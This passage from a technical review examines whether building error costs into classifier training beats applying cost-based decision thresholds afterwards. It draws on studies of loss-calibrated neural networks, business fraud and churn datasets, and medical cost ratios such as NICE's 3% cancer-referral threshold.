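The second experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and varied the size of the network and the amount of label noise. Cobb and colleagues trained networks with a single hidden layer on only 2,500 images and tested them on 10,000 images with correct labels. To add noise, they replaced the labels of 10%, 25% or 50% of the training images with random digits. They repeated each experiment with ten random seeds.

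The utility function favours the digits 3 and 8, which are easy to confuse. It assigns 1 to a correct answer, 0.3 to a wrong answer of "3" or "8", and 0 to any other wrong answer. All three networks again gave the answer with the highest expected utility.

Without label noise, the standard, weighted and loss-calibrated networks achieved similar utility at every network size, even though Cobb and colleagues present the experiment as a test of limited capacity. With 50% noise, the loss-calibrated network had the highest utility, and the weighted network did worse than the standard one.

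In the 2018 experiment, Cobb and colleagues gave the digits 3 and 8 a higher weight than the others. In the doctoral thesis *The Practicalities of Scaling Bayesian Neural Networks to Real-World Applications* (2019), Cobb instead chose the weights with a grid search, which tries many values and keeps the best. The search gave 3 and 8 a lower weight, 0.7 compared with 1 for the other digits. With these weights, the loss-calibrated network still did best at 50% noise, but the differences were small, with the utilities of all three methods between roughly 0.88 and 0.915. In a separate run, Cobb raised the weights on 3 and 8, and the weighted network again did worse.

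The recorded probabilities explain why the digits that the utility function favours have a weight below 1. When half the labels are random, a digit with a true probability of q has a recorded probability of 0.5q + 0.05. This brings the probabilities closer together, and because a wrong "3" still has some utility, the utility rule then chooses "3" and "8" too often.

Consider an image that could be only a 7 or a 3. The table gives the true probability of a 7 above which each network would answer "7", assuming unlimited data and capacity:

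| Training labels | Weight on 3 and 8 | Switches to "7" above |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 1 | 0.59 |
| Half random | 1 | 0.75 |
| Half random | 2 | 0.89 |
| Half random | 0.7 | 0.67 |

The first row gives the right decision for this utility function. Noise makes the standard network answer "3" too often, and a weight of 2 worsens this because it counts the preference for 3 and 8 a second time. A weight of 0.7 partly offsets the noise. The ranking of the weighted and standard networks could therefore arise without overfitting, although a network trained on only 2,500 images probably overfits as well.

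The utility term may also help for a reason unrelated to error costs. Suppose the loss-calibrated network currently answers "7". Any digit other than 7 would earn this answer almost nothing, so the expected utility is close to the probability of a 7 and the utility term is close to

−log p(7)

This is the cross-entropy of an image labelled "7", so the network's own answer acts as a second label, as it did for the untreated patients in the earlier two-class example. For a perfectly clear 7, the recorded labels alone give an ideal output of 0.55, because half of them are random. Adding the network's own answer raises this to 0.775, so the output can be further off before the utility rule chooses a different digit.

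Training with a utility function makes a network less sensitive to wrong labels if most of its answers are already right. A utility function that treats every mistake equally would have the same benefit. To separate this benefit from the effect of unequal utilities, an engineer could train a network with a utility of 1 for any correct answer and 0 for any mistake, then apply the unequal utilities only to its final decisions. Cobb and colleagues did not include such a network in their tests.

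Cobb's thesis tests how the results depend on M, a small constant that keeps every utility above zero. As M falls from 1 towards zero, the utility of the loss-calibrated network's decisions rises and then levels off. At larger values of M, the loss-calibrated network performs more like the standard network. These results fit the theory that adding a constant to every utility weakens the utility term. The test does not show which of the two effects improves the decisions, because a larger M weakens both.

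The formula for the baseline in the appendix to the 2018 paper is also wrong. It gives weighted cross-entropy without its logarithm, as a weighted sum of probabilities. A network trained on that formula would not be using cross-entropy. The thesis prints the formula with the logarithm and the minus sign, so the earlier version is probably a misprint. In *LCBNN*, the public code for the paper, Cobb claims better performance in the two small experiments only "in the presence of noisy labels".

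### Street scenes and the decision rule

The third experiment used a larger network and a practical task. Its data came from CamVid, a public collection of street scenes filmed from a moving car, in which every pixel has a label such as road, tree or pedestrian. Cobb and colleagues added no label noise to these data. They trained a network with nine convolutional layers and about 5.5 million parameters on 367 images and tested it on 233.

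A correct label earns a utility of 0.8. A wrong label earns 0.4 if the network chose "car", "pedestrian" or "cyclist", 0 if it chose "sky" or "building", and 0.2 otherwise. Confusing pedestrians with cyclists counts as correct. Labelling every pixel "car" would therefore earn slightly more than 0.4 on average.

This function is only mildly asymmetric. The network loses 0.6 of the possible utility if it labels a pedestrian as road, and 0.4 if it labels road as a pedestrian. A missed pedestrian is 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm, so the network should predict "pedestrian" when the probability of one is above 40%.

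The table shows the average utility on the test images, first when each network chose the most likely class and then when it chose the class with the highest expected utility. The ± figures come from Cobb's thesis, because the 2018 paper gives none.

| Training | Most likely class | Highest expected utility | Gain from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.619 ± 0.007 | 0.676 ± 0.003 | 0.057 |
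| Weighted cross-entropy | 0.633 ± 0.010 | 0.682 ± 0.009 | 0.049 |
| Loss-calibrated | 0.652 ± 0.002 | 0.685 ± 0.003 | 0.033 |

The decision rule mattered much more than the training objective. It raised the standard network's utility by 0.057, while loss calibration added only another 0.009. A standard network with the rule also did better than a loss-calibrated network without it. Engineers can get most of the benefit by leaving training unchanged and applying the utility function afterwards.

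Weighting improved the utility here, both before and after the rule was applied. After the rule, the loss-calibrated network was only 0.003 ahead of the weighted one, well within the variation of the weighted network's results. Cobb took the weights from an existing scheme that gives rarer classes higher weights, so weights chosen for this utility function might have done better or worse.

Loss calibration had a clearer advantage in accuracy than in utility. The decision rule lowered the standard network's pixel accuracy from 81.1% to 78.1%, because it favours less serious mistakes even when that means making more of them. The loss-calibrated network's accuracy fell only from 82.5% to 81.8%, and its utility was slightly higher than the standard network's.

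Cobb and colleagues also measured the overlap between the predicted and the true regions for each class. This score, called intersection over union, is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one of them. All the scores are for decisions made with the utility rule:

| Training | Car | Pedestrian | Road | Tree | Average of all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
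| Weighted cross-entropy | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Loss-calibrated | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.42 |

The loss-calibrated network did better than both alternatives on cars and pedestrians, and not noticeably worse on roads and trees. Neither the paper nor the thesis gives error bars for these scores. Even the best pedestrian score is very low. Only 13% of the pixels that either the network or the human annotators marked as pedestrian were marked by both.

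The overlap score also doesn't measure how many pedestrians the networks missed. It penalizes missed pixels and false alarms alike, although the utility rule is designed to accept extra false alarms. The standard network's score of 0.06 could mean that it missed most pedestrian pixels or that it marked far too many other pixels as pedestrians. The share of true pedestrian pixels that each network found would show which, but Cobb and colleagues do not report it.

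The thesis also maps the networks' uncertainty for one street scene. The loss-calibrated network was more certain about the pedestrian and uncertain mainly around the edges, which Cobb describes as better calibrated for the task. But the utility term reinforces the network's current answer even if it is wrong, so greater certainty is not evidence of better calibration.

### Correcting the predictions of a finished network

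No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have replicated these experiments. The closest earlier follow-up is *Post-hoc loss-calibration for Bayesian neural networks* (Vadera, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021), which includes label noise and the street scenes. Its method corrects the predictions without changing the approximate posterior.

The method starts with a trained Bayesian network that gives each input x a probability p(y) for every class y. A second network learns corrected probabilities q(y) from additional inputs that need no labels. For each input, training alternates between choosing the decision c with the lowest expected cost under q and adjusting q to increase

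−Σ_y q(y) × ℓ(c, y) / M − KL(q || p)

Here ℓ(c, y) is the cost of decision c when the true class is y, and M is the highest cost in the table. The first term lowers the apparent cost of the current decision, and the second keeps the corrected probabilities close to the original ones.

If the hospital changes the costs it assigns to errors, it has to retrain the second network but not the Bayesian one. The second network makes decisions faster, though, because it needs only one run of a single network instead of an average over many.

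The objective does not contain any information about where the original network is wrong, however. Vadera and colleagues derive it from a version with a utility function u. For a fixed decision c, the highest possible value of that version is

log Σ_y p(y) × u(c, y)

This is the logarithm of the decision's expected utility under the original probabilities. The best decision is therefore the one the ordinary rule would choose without any correction. With unlimited capacity and perfect training, the second network would change the probabilities but none of the decisions.

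The objective used in training replaces the logarithm of the utility with a linear approximation, which can change decisions slightly. In the first experiment, a missed positive costs 1 and a false alarm costs 0.1, so the correct threshold is 0.1 / 1.1 = 0.091. The best solution of the approximate objective has a threshold of 0.131. This higher threshold would make the decisions worse if the original probabilities were correct.

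In that experiment, they simulated ten training sets with 90 negative and 10 positive cases each. They fitted the Bayesian network in three ways and measured the average cost of its decisions with and without the correction:

| How the posterior was approximated | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Variational inference | 0.019 ± 0.011 | 0.016 ± 0.010 |
| Sampling | 0.018 ± 0.008 | 0.017 ± 0.009 |
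| Gaussian fitted around the best parameters | 0.021 ± 0.007 | 0.018 ± 0.008 |

The corrected decisions had a lower average loss each time, but the differences were much smaller than the variation between datasets. Vadera and colleagues call the gains marginal and suggest that the original approximations were already good in such a simple problem.

The noise experiment used MNIST and CIFAR-10 with between 30% and 70% of the training labels replaced by random ones. A wrong answer incurred a loss of 0.7 if the network chose one of two favoured classes and 1 otherwise. The comparison included a network trained with higher class weights on the favoured classes and a sampling version of loss calibration. Each method was run five times.

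At low noise, the correction performed about as well as loss calibration and slightly better than class weighting and the uncorrected Bayesian network. At moderate noise, it had lower error costs than all three. Every method deteriorated sharply at the highest noise levels. The correction also gave higher accuracy, so it did not lower error costs only by replacing serious mistakes with less serious ones.

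Since an ideal correction would hardly change the decisions, the gain probably comes from how the second network learns. It trains on randomly altered copies of the images, which may smooth out some of the original network's errors. Vadera and colleagues partly checked this with a "student", a single network that learns to imitate the Bayesian network's average predictions. The correction did better than the student at moderate noise, so imitation alone does not explain the gain. But the corrected network started from the student and trained for longer, so a student with the same additional training and no cost term would have been a stronger control.

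They also tested decisions with an option to refer an image to an expert. The networks classified CIFAR-10 photographs rotated by up to 30 degrees, with a cost of 1 for any mistake and a lower cost for a referral. The correction gave lower costs than both the uncorrected and the loss-calibrated networks at every referral cost tested. Because all mistakes had the same cost, this result concerns when to refer an image rather than which mistakes to avoid.

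On the street scenes, the corrected network had higher overlap scores than Cobb and colleagues' loss-calibrated dropout network for cars, pedestrians and cyclists, and on average over all classes. However, Vadera and colleagues fine-tuned the dropout network for 1,000 steps and trained their own correction for 15,000, so the result may understate what loss calibration can do.

### Chest X-rays with few COVID-19 cases

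The only direct medical comparison is by Ghoshal and Tucker (2022), in *On Calibrated Model Uncertainty in Deep Learning*. They used 5,941 chest X-rays from patients with healthy lungs, bacterial pneumonia, other viral pneumonia or COVID-19. Only 68 images showed COVID-19. They used 80% of the images for training and the rest for testing, and obtained these results:

| Training | Accuracy | Expected loss | Expected calibration error |
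|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.12% | 0.20 | 13.27 |
| Weighted cross-entropy | 74.09% | 0.16 | 4.71 |
| Loss-calibrated | 80.88% | 0.12 | 7.01 |

Loss calibration had the highest accuracy and the lowest expected loss. Weighting again improved on standard training, unlike with noisy labels, and had the lowest calibration error. The loss-calibrated network did best and the weighted one worst on a separate measure comparing the error rate with the network's estimated uncertainty.

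The loss-calibrated network's lower expected loss came almost entirely from making fewer mistakes. Dividing the expected loss by the error rate gives about 0.67 per mistake for the standard network, 0.62 for the weighted one and 0.63 for the loss-calibrated one. Compared with weighting, loss calibration reduced the error rate by about a quarter but did not reduce the average loss per mistake. Better training in general could produce this kind of improvement, even if every error carried the same loss.

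The utility table does little to push the network towards predicting COVID-19. It assigns the same utility, 1.2, to calling a COVID-19 patient healthy and to calling a healthy patient infected. It therefore treats the two mistakes as equally bad, although Ghoshal and Tucker introduce the method as a way to avoid missed cases.

The test set could have contained only about 14 COVID-19 images, and the results come from a single split without error bars. The COVID-19 images also came from a different collection from the other images, so a network might have learned to recognise the source of an image rather than the disease.

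Ghoshal and Tucker (2020), in *Estimating Uncertainty and Interpretability in Deep Learning for Coronavirus (COVID-19) Detection*, had already used the same images with weighted cross-entropy. The class weights were 50 for COVID-19, 2 for healthy lungs and for bacterial pneumonia, and 1 for other viral pneumonia. One healthy lung mislabelled as COVID-19 would therefore have counted as much as 25 correctly labelled ones, in a training set with about 54 COVID-19 images. Like Cobb and colleagues, Ghoshal and Tucker print the weighted loss without its logarithm. They do not test loss calibration.

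Most of these experiments used cost ratios far below those of serious medical decisions. In the digit experiments, missing a 3 or 8 was about 1.4 times as bad as wrongly predicting one, and calling a severe diabetic healthy was 2.2 times as bad as the reverse. Only the simulated data of Vadera and colleagues had a ratio as high as 10 to 1, and the gains there were marginal. None of these tests showed that loss calibration helps at 19 to 1 or 99 to 1, where a few wrong labels can do the most damage.

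## When including costs in training lowers the cost of decisions

Adjusting predictions after training worked better for large networks on chest X-rays, while some linear models made lower-cost decisions when the training loss included the costs. According to research on data-driven decisions, much of this difference depends on whether the model can represent the truth and, if it can't, on how large the resulting error is compared with the random error from limited data.

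### Regret and the efficiency of maximum likelihood

*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of making decisions with a statistical model. Estimate-then-optimise, which includes post-training adjustment, fits the model by maximum likelihood and then chooses the decision with the lowest expected cost under the fitted model. For a classifier, maximum likelihood means minimising cross-entropy. Integrated estimation chooses the parameters that would have led to the lowest-cost decisions on the training data.

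The measure of success is regret, the extra cost of a decision compared with the best one:

R(w) = v(w) − v(w*)

The regret of a decision w is v(w) − v(w*), where v(w) is the true expected cost of w and w* is the best decision. If not treating a sick patient costs 19 and treating a healthy one costs 1, then for a patient with a 10% risk, treating has an expected cost of 0.9 and not treating has an expected cost of 1.9, so not treating has a regret of 1.

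If the model can represent the truth, the regret of both methods falls towards zero, roughly in proportion to 1/n for n training examples. Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that, in this case, estimate-then-optimise is no more likely than integrated estimation to exceed any given level of regret in large samples. If the model is misspecified, the regret of either method can level off above zero. Integrated estimation levels off at the same value or a lower one, because with enough data it finds the parameters that give the lowest regret the model can achieve.

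The first result follows from the efficiency of maximum likelihood. The expected cost is flat at its minimum, so regret grows with the square of the parameter error when that error is small. Average regret therefore depends on the variance of the estimates. Maximum likelihood has the lowest variance allowed by the Cramér–Rao bound in large samples when the model is correct.

In one of their test problems, a shop orders stock before it knows the demand. Each unit it is short costs 5 and each unsold unit costs 1, so the best order is the amount that demand exceeds one time in six. In a simplified version with one product, whose demand is normally distributed with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, the best order is 3 + 0.97 = 3.97.

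Suppose the shop knows the standard deviation but not the mean. Estimate-then-optimise averages the demand on n past days and adds 0.97, so its order has a variance of 1/n. Integrated estimation picks the order that would have been cheapest on those days, the amount that one in six past demands exceeded. This order has a variance of about 2.2/n, because the method uses only whether each demand was above or below the order and ignores the size of the difference. The average regret is about 0.75/n for the first method and 1.67/n for the second.

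Now suppose the shop wrongly believes that the standard deviation is 2. Estimate-then-optimise adds 1.93 to the mean and orders too much, with a regret of about 0.50 however many days of data it has. Integrated estimation settles on a mean of 2.03, which is wrong but offsets the error in the standard deviation, so the order is still 3.97.

Elmachtoub and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with five products and only 10 to 50 observations. As they made the assumed standard deviations less accurate, the ranking of the methods gradually reversed.

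Their theorem does not strictly cover a medical classifier. It assumes the best decision changes smoothly with the model's parameters, whereas the decision to treat changes abruptly at the threshold. It also assumes a single parameter setting is best, whereas many settings of a large neural network can produce the same outputs. They also caution that a correct model may need so many parameters that a small, slightly wrong model does better on limited data.

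### Models that are nearly right

In the 2023 theory, the ranking of the two methods switches as soon as the model is wrong at all. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, point out that this is hard to apply because every real model is at least slightly wrong. They prove a more gradual result for finite samples. Integrated estimation is less likely than estimate-then-optimise to produce large regrets when the model is wrong enough, but estimate-then-optimise can still have the advantage when the model is nearly right.

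*The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's error with the random error in the estimates, which is proportional to 1/√n. If the model's error is much smaller, estimate-then-optimise has the lowest regret. If it is much larger, integrated estimation does better. When the two are of similar size, neither method is always better, because integrated estimation has a smaller systematic error but a larger random one.

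For the shop, integrated estimation and estimating first perform equally well when the assumed standard deviation is wrong by about 1.14/√n, where n is the number of days of data. Integrated estimation is better when the error exceeds this threshold, which is 16% with 50 days of data and 1.6% with 5,000. More data therefore makes integrated estimation more attractive if the model stays the same, while a more flexible model makes estimating first more attractive. Engineers often enlarge their models as they collect more data, so the two effects can cancel out.

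Lan and colleagues also show that some errors in a model hardly affect the decisions based on it. For example, estimate-then-optimise will find the shop's best order even if demand isn't normally distributed, as long as that order is still 0.97 above the mean.

### Yes-or-no decisions

A similar result holds for decisions that switch at a threshold. *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) covers costs that are linear in the decision, with yes-or-no classification as a special case.

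In their simplest example, a measurement x is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The average advantage of one answer over the other is proportional to x, so the best cut-off is 0, and a cut-off of θ has a regret of θ²/2. The model has the correct form and only the cut-off is unknown. With n training examples and noise with a standard deviation of 1, estimating the relation by least squares and then choosing the cut-off gives an average regret of 1/(2n). Choosing the cut-off with the lowest cost on the training data did worse in simulations with 32 to 2,048 examples, where its regret fell roughly in proportion to n^(−2/3). At these rates, reducing regret to a tenth takes 10 times as much data with the first method and about 30 times as much with the second.

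The second method needs more data because it uses only which side of the cut-off each example falls on. It cannot distinguish two cut-offs that lie between the same two neighbouring examples. Least squares also uses the form of the relation, so examples far from the cut-off help to locate it.

This advantage holds only if the model is correct and not too many cases lie very close to the threshold. Without the second condition, the regret of both methods may fall only in proportion to 1/√n. Hu and colleagues also found that training on costs can help when a model is deliberately simple and therefore bound to be wrong.

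### Nine business datasets

Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues, in *Predict-then-optimize or predict-and-optimize?*, made the broadest direct comparison for classification. They used nine public datasets in which the cost of a mistake differs from case to case:

| Application | Datasets | Records in each | Positive cases | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
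| Payment fraud | 2 | 282,982 and 590,540 | 0.16% and 3.5% | 10 for an investigation | Amount of the payment |
| Direct marketing | 2 | 45,211 and 191,779 | 11.7% and 5.1% | 1 or 0.68 for a contact | Lost income |
| Customers who leave | 2 | 7,032 and 9,379 | 26.6% and 4.8% | 2 monthly fees in the first dataset | 12 monthly fees in the first dataset |
| Loan defaults | 3 | 18,917 to 112,915 | 6.7% to 22.1% | Depends on the loan | Depends on the loan |

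They trained logistic regression, a neural network with one hidden layer, and gradient boosting. Each model had three versions, trained with plain cross-entropy, cross-entropy weighted by the costs of each case, and the expected-cost loss. They then applied nine threshold rules to every version:

- the threshold implied by each case's own costs, with and without recalibration by isotonic regression
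- a single threshold implied by the average costs, again with and without recalibration
- a single threshold tuned on held-out data for the individual costs, the average costs or the F1 score
- the share of positive cases in the data
- 0.5

The measure was savings, the share of the cost that a model avoids compared with the cheaper of two simple policies, acting on every case or on none. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does worse than the simple policy scores below 0. The table gives the averages over all nine datasets for four of the rules:

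| Model | Training loss | Each case's own threshold | Own threshold after recalibration | One tuned threshold | Threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Cross-entropy | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Logistic regression | Weighted | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Logistic regression | Expected cost | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Neural network | Cross-entropy | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
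| Neural network | Weighted | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Neural network | Expected cost | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Gradient boosting | Cross-entropy | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Gradient boosting | Weighted | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Gradient boosting | Expected cost | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

The neural network and gradient boosting gave the best results when trained with plain cross-entropy and given a separate threshold for each case. With these thresholds, training on expected cost instead of cross-entropy raised savings from 0.36 to 0.38 for logistic regression, but lowered savings from 0.41 to 0.36 for the neural network and from 0.41 to 0.39 for boosting. This fits the theory, since logistic regression is the least flexible of the three and the most likely to be misspecified.

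The decision rule mattered far more than the loss. Replacing a threshold of 0.5 with individual thresholds raised the savings of the plain neural network from 0.12 to 0.41. When the network trained with each loss used its best rule, the savings were 0.41, 0.40 and 0.39. Vanderschueren and colleagues give no error bars for these averages, so these small differences may be due to chance.

Counting the costs twice, in training and again in the threshold, reduced the weighted network's savings from 0.40 at a threshold of 0.5 to 0.13 at the thresholds implied by the costs. If an investigation costs 10, for example, counting twice means that the bank would investigate a payment of 1,000 whenever the risk of fraud was above about 1 in 10,000, instead of 1 in 100. With the share of positive cases as the threshold, weighted logistic regression had savings of −1.33, so its decisions cost 2.3 times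 as much as the simple policy.

The Brier scores confirm that the outputs were no longer probabilities:

| Training loss | Brier score before recalibration | Brier score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Weighted cross-entropy | 0.13 to 0.16 | 0.07 to 0.08 |
| Expected cost | 0.19 to 0.24 | 0.07 to 0.08 |

Recalibration raised the weighted network's savings from 0.13 to 0.36. The models trained on expected cost had the worst Brier scores, but their savings depended much less on the threshold. Their outputs probably lay close to 0 or 1, as the theory of this loss predicts, so most thresholds led to the same decisions.

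Training with costs helped when every case had to share one threshold. The expected-cost loss raised savings from 0.36 to 0.39 for boosting, and weighting raised savings from 0.35 to 0.39 for the neural network. The models could learn from the inputs which cases were expensive, while the single threshold could not take this into account.

Most of that benefit disappeared when Vanderschueren and colleagues trained with average costs instead of individual ones. With recalibrated outputs and a single threshold implied by the average costs, the savings were:

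| Model | Cross-entropy | Weighted by average costs | Expected cost with average costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Neural network | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.35 |

This comparison is most relevant to a hospital that uses one cost ratio for all its patients. Including costs in training helped only logistic regression, and the gain was small.

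Cost-sensitive training has a clearer advantage in the study when expected cost is calculated directly from the models' outputs. The models trained on expected cost had by far the lowest cost on this measure. But the calculation assumes that a bank investigates each payment with a probability equal to the model's output. A bank with calibrated probabilities would instead compare them with a threshold, so the savings are a better guide.

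Results from business data apply only partly to medicine. Some of the datasets are as imbalanced as a screening programme, and the arithmetic of double counting is the same in any field. But a bank can read the cost of a missed fraud from the payment, while a hospital has to judge how bad a missed disease is. The inputs were also tables with 10 to 431 columns. A network that reads X-rays or street scenes must learn its own features from images, and costs in the loss could affect that learning in ways that experiments with these small models cannot show. The results apply even less to driving, where a car makes a series of connected decisions and may detect a pedestrian one frame after missing them.

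### Errors that recalibration can and cannot repair

An engineer with a trained model needs to know whether a better threshold is enough or the model needs more training. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) answers this by dividing regret into two parts. The first comes from poor calibration. The second, called grouping regret, comes from giving the same output to patients with different risks.

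Suppose the patients with a certain output have an average true risk of c, and the correct threshold is t. If the output leads to the wrong decision for this group, the calibration regret per patient is

(c_FP + c_FN) × |c − t|

and otherwise it is zero. At costs of 1 and 19, consider patients whose predicted risk is 3% but whose average risk is really 8%. The hospital leaves them untreated, with a regret of 20 × 0.03 = 0.6 per patient. If the model had predicted 30%, the error in the probability would have been larger but the regret would have been zero, because the hospital would have treated them anyway. This is why general measures of calibration can be a poor guide to the cost of decisions.

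Recalibration removes this part of the regret, because t is the right threshold for calibrated outputs. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that moving the threshold works equally well if the true frequency always rises with the output.

Grouping regret remains even after perfect recalibration. Suppose a model assigns a 6% risk to every patient in a group where half have a 1% risk and half have an 11% risk. The output is calibrated, and the hospital treats everyone at an average cost of 0.94. Treating only the higher-risk half would cost 0.54, so the regret is 0.40. The small model in the earlier example with three patient groups failed in the same way.

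Nobody knows the true risk of each patient, so grouping regret has to be estimated. Perez-Lebel and colleagues divide the patients who share an output into regions with similar inputs, and measure how much the frequency of the disease varies between them. If V is the variance of the true risks in the group and d is the distance between its average risk and the threshold, the grouping regret is at most

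½ × (c_FP + c_FN) × (√(V + d²) − d)

For the group above, V is 0.0025 and d is 0.01, which gives a limit of 0.41. With the same variance around an average risk of 30%, the limit falls to 0.05. Further training therefore helps most when patients with different risks share an output near the threshold.

These estimates were tested on hate-speech detection with six pretrained language models, 14 datasets and 11 thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99. The estimated calibration regret accounted for 88% of the variation in how much isotonic regression improved the decisions. The usual calibration measures, including expected calibration error, were very weakly related to that improvement. The estimated grouping regret accounted for about half of the variation in how much further training improved the decisions beyond recalibration, compared with at most 10% for AUC, the Brier score and the calibration measures.

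Isotonic regression improved decisions more than the four other recalibration methods and was at least ten times faster. Retraining the last layer of the network, or training a second model on the network's inputs and outputs, improved decisions further, but when the second model used boosted trees, it took about ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression.

High grouping regret is a reason to improve the model, but not necessarily to put costs in its loss. In these tests, additional training improved the probabilities, and the costs affected only the decision threshold. A cost-sensitive loss is useful more specifically when the model is too small to separate all the groups.

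### Decisions that combine many predictions

The strongest results for training on costs come from optimisation problems in which one decision depends on many predictions. For example, a factory may predict the price of electricity for every hour of the next day and then schedule its machines. If it overestimates every price by the same amount, the squared error can be large, but the cheapest schedule for a fixed amount of work doesn't change. Even a small error can lead to a more expensive schedule if it makes the factory confuse a cheap hour with an expensive one. Decision-focused learning trains the prediction model on the cost of the resulting schedule.

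*Benchmarking PtO and PnO Methods in the Predictive Combinatorial Optimization Regime* (Geng, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 methods on eight problems of this kind, including energy scheduling and the allocation of advertising budgets. Decision-focused methods did better than separate prediction and optimisation on seven of the eight problems, but no single design was best on all of them.

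This is consistent with the results from the business datasets. A two-class decision depends on one probability and one threshold, so an engineer can easily correct a systematic error after training. No single threshold can correct the prediction errors behind a schedule, because a schedule depends on how dozens of predictions compare with each other.

*The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing* (Cameron, Hartford and colleagues, 2022) identifies another reason for the difference, which arises when a cost depends on several uncertain quantities together. It constructs cases where predicting the quantities separately is worse by an unlimited amount, and others where it is optimal. Suppose two quantities are each 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the cost is their product. The average cost is 2 if they always move together and 0 if they always move in opposite directions. Predicting each quantity's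 average separately and multiplying the results gives 1 × 1 = 1 in both cases.

Fraud detection avoids this problem because the bank knows the payment amount before it decides. A doctor could face it when unsure both whether a patient has a disease and how severe it is. Multiplying the predicted risk by the average severity among all patients would give the wrong expected harm if the patients most likely to be ill also tend to have severe disease. Predicting the expected harm directly would solve the problem without a decision-focused loss.

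Even in optimisation problems, training on a decision-based loss may have only a limited effect on what a network learns. In *Performance and Interaction Assessment of Neural Network Architectures and Bivariate Smart Predict-Then-Optimize*, Wen et al. (2025) trained pairs of networks for two trading problems, using either squared error or a loss equal to the regret of the resulting decision. Networks trained only on the decision loss did not consistently have the lowest regret. After careful tuning, networks trained on either loss learned very similar patterns from the inputs and differed mainly in their biases, the constants added in each layer.

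In a two-class network, changing the last layer's bias adds the same amount to the log-odds of every case, which is equivalent to moving the decision threshold. Biases in earlier layers can have more complicated effects, and trading is not a classification task. Still, the finding suggests that part of what a network learns from a decision-based loss could be added after training. Wen et al. recommend training with squared error first, so that the network learns the patterns in the data before it learns to make decisions from them.

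## Setting and revising error costs in medical prediction

Every method for handling unequal errors needs a cost ratio, and a hospital can't calculate one from X-rays and diagnoses alone. Somebody has to judge how many false alarms a missed case is worth. Doctors, patients and health services often disagree about this, and they may revise their judgement after an engineer has trained the model.

### Eliciting a cost ratio

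Most people find it easier to name a risk at which they would act than to compare two harms directly. A man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20% regards a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, according to *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) suggests asking how many false alarms a doctor would accept to find one case. A doctor who would accept 16 unnecessary operations to find one ovarian cancer has a risk threshold of 1 / (1 + 16), or about 6%.

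They reach the same figure from estimates of harm, using the example of ADNEX, a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. They put the chance of death or serious illness at 95% for a woman whose cancer the model misses, 15% for a woman whose cancer it finds, and 5% for a woman who has an unnecessary operation. Finding a cancer therefore lowers the chance of harm by 80 percentage points and an unnecessary operation adds 5, a ratio of 16 to 1.

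Researchers often choose the threshold from the data instead, for example by minimising the number of mistakes. For ADNEX this gives 31%. The table's figures are for 1,000 women, 410 of them with cancer, and are calculated from the sensitivity and specificity that Wynants and colleagues report. The last column counts the women who die or become seriously ill because of a wrong decision.

| Threshold | How it was chosen | Cancers missed | Unnecessary operations | Women seriously harmed |
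|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | From the harms | 8 | 230 | 18 |
| 31% | Fewest mistakes | 49 | 89 | 44 |
| 41% | Share of women with cancer | 70 | 71 | 59 |

Surveys can elicit thresholds from larger groups. *General practitioners' clinical decision-making in patients that could have cancer* presented doctors in Baltic and Nordic countries with four invented patients whose cancer risks ranged from 1.2% to 3.6%. The suspected cancer differed between patients, so a doctor's answers do not identify a single threshold.

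Dennison, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-based innovations in cancer screening and diagnosis*, asked 1,202 members of the British public to choose between risk assessments that differed in sensitivity, specificity and four other features. Choices like these show how much specificity people would give up for more sensitivity, but converting that trade-off into a ratio of the cost of a missed case to the cost of a false alarm requires the prevalence. Suppose people would give up two percentage points of specificity for one of sensitivity. The implied cost ratio is 2 × 97 / 3, or about 65 to 1, if 3% of patients are ill, but falls to about 4.7 to 1 if 30% are.

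### The 3% threshold for suspected cancer

*Suspected cancer* (2015), a guideline from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England, helps British family doctors decide whom to refer for urgent cancer tests. It generally recommends urgent referral or testing for symptoms that indicate cancer in at least 3% of the people who have them. Few recommendations in the previous guideline had corresponded to a risk below 5%. NICE wanted a lower threshold to improve diagnosis, and chose 3% after considering the financial cost and clinical drawbacks of testing more people.

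Under the simple cost matrix, lowering the threshold from 5% to 3% raises the implied cost ratio from 19 to about 32. NICE describes the 3% figure as a pragmatic consensus in its *Stakeholder consultation comments table*; the committee did not derive it from a cost ratio. An article in the doctors' magazine Pulse, *NICE has missed a key opportunity to improve early cancer diagnosis*, complained that the panel had given no cogent argument for the figure. For children and young people, NICE recommends action at lower risks without naming a figure, so the implied ratio for them is above 32.

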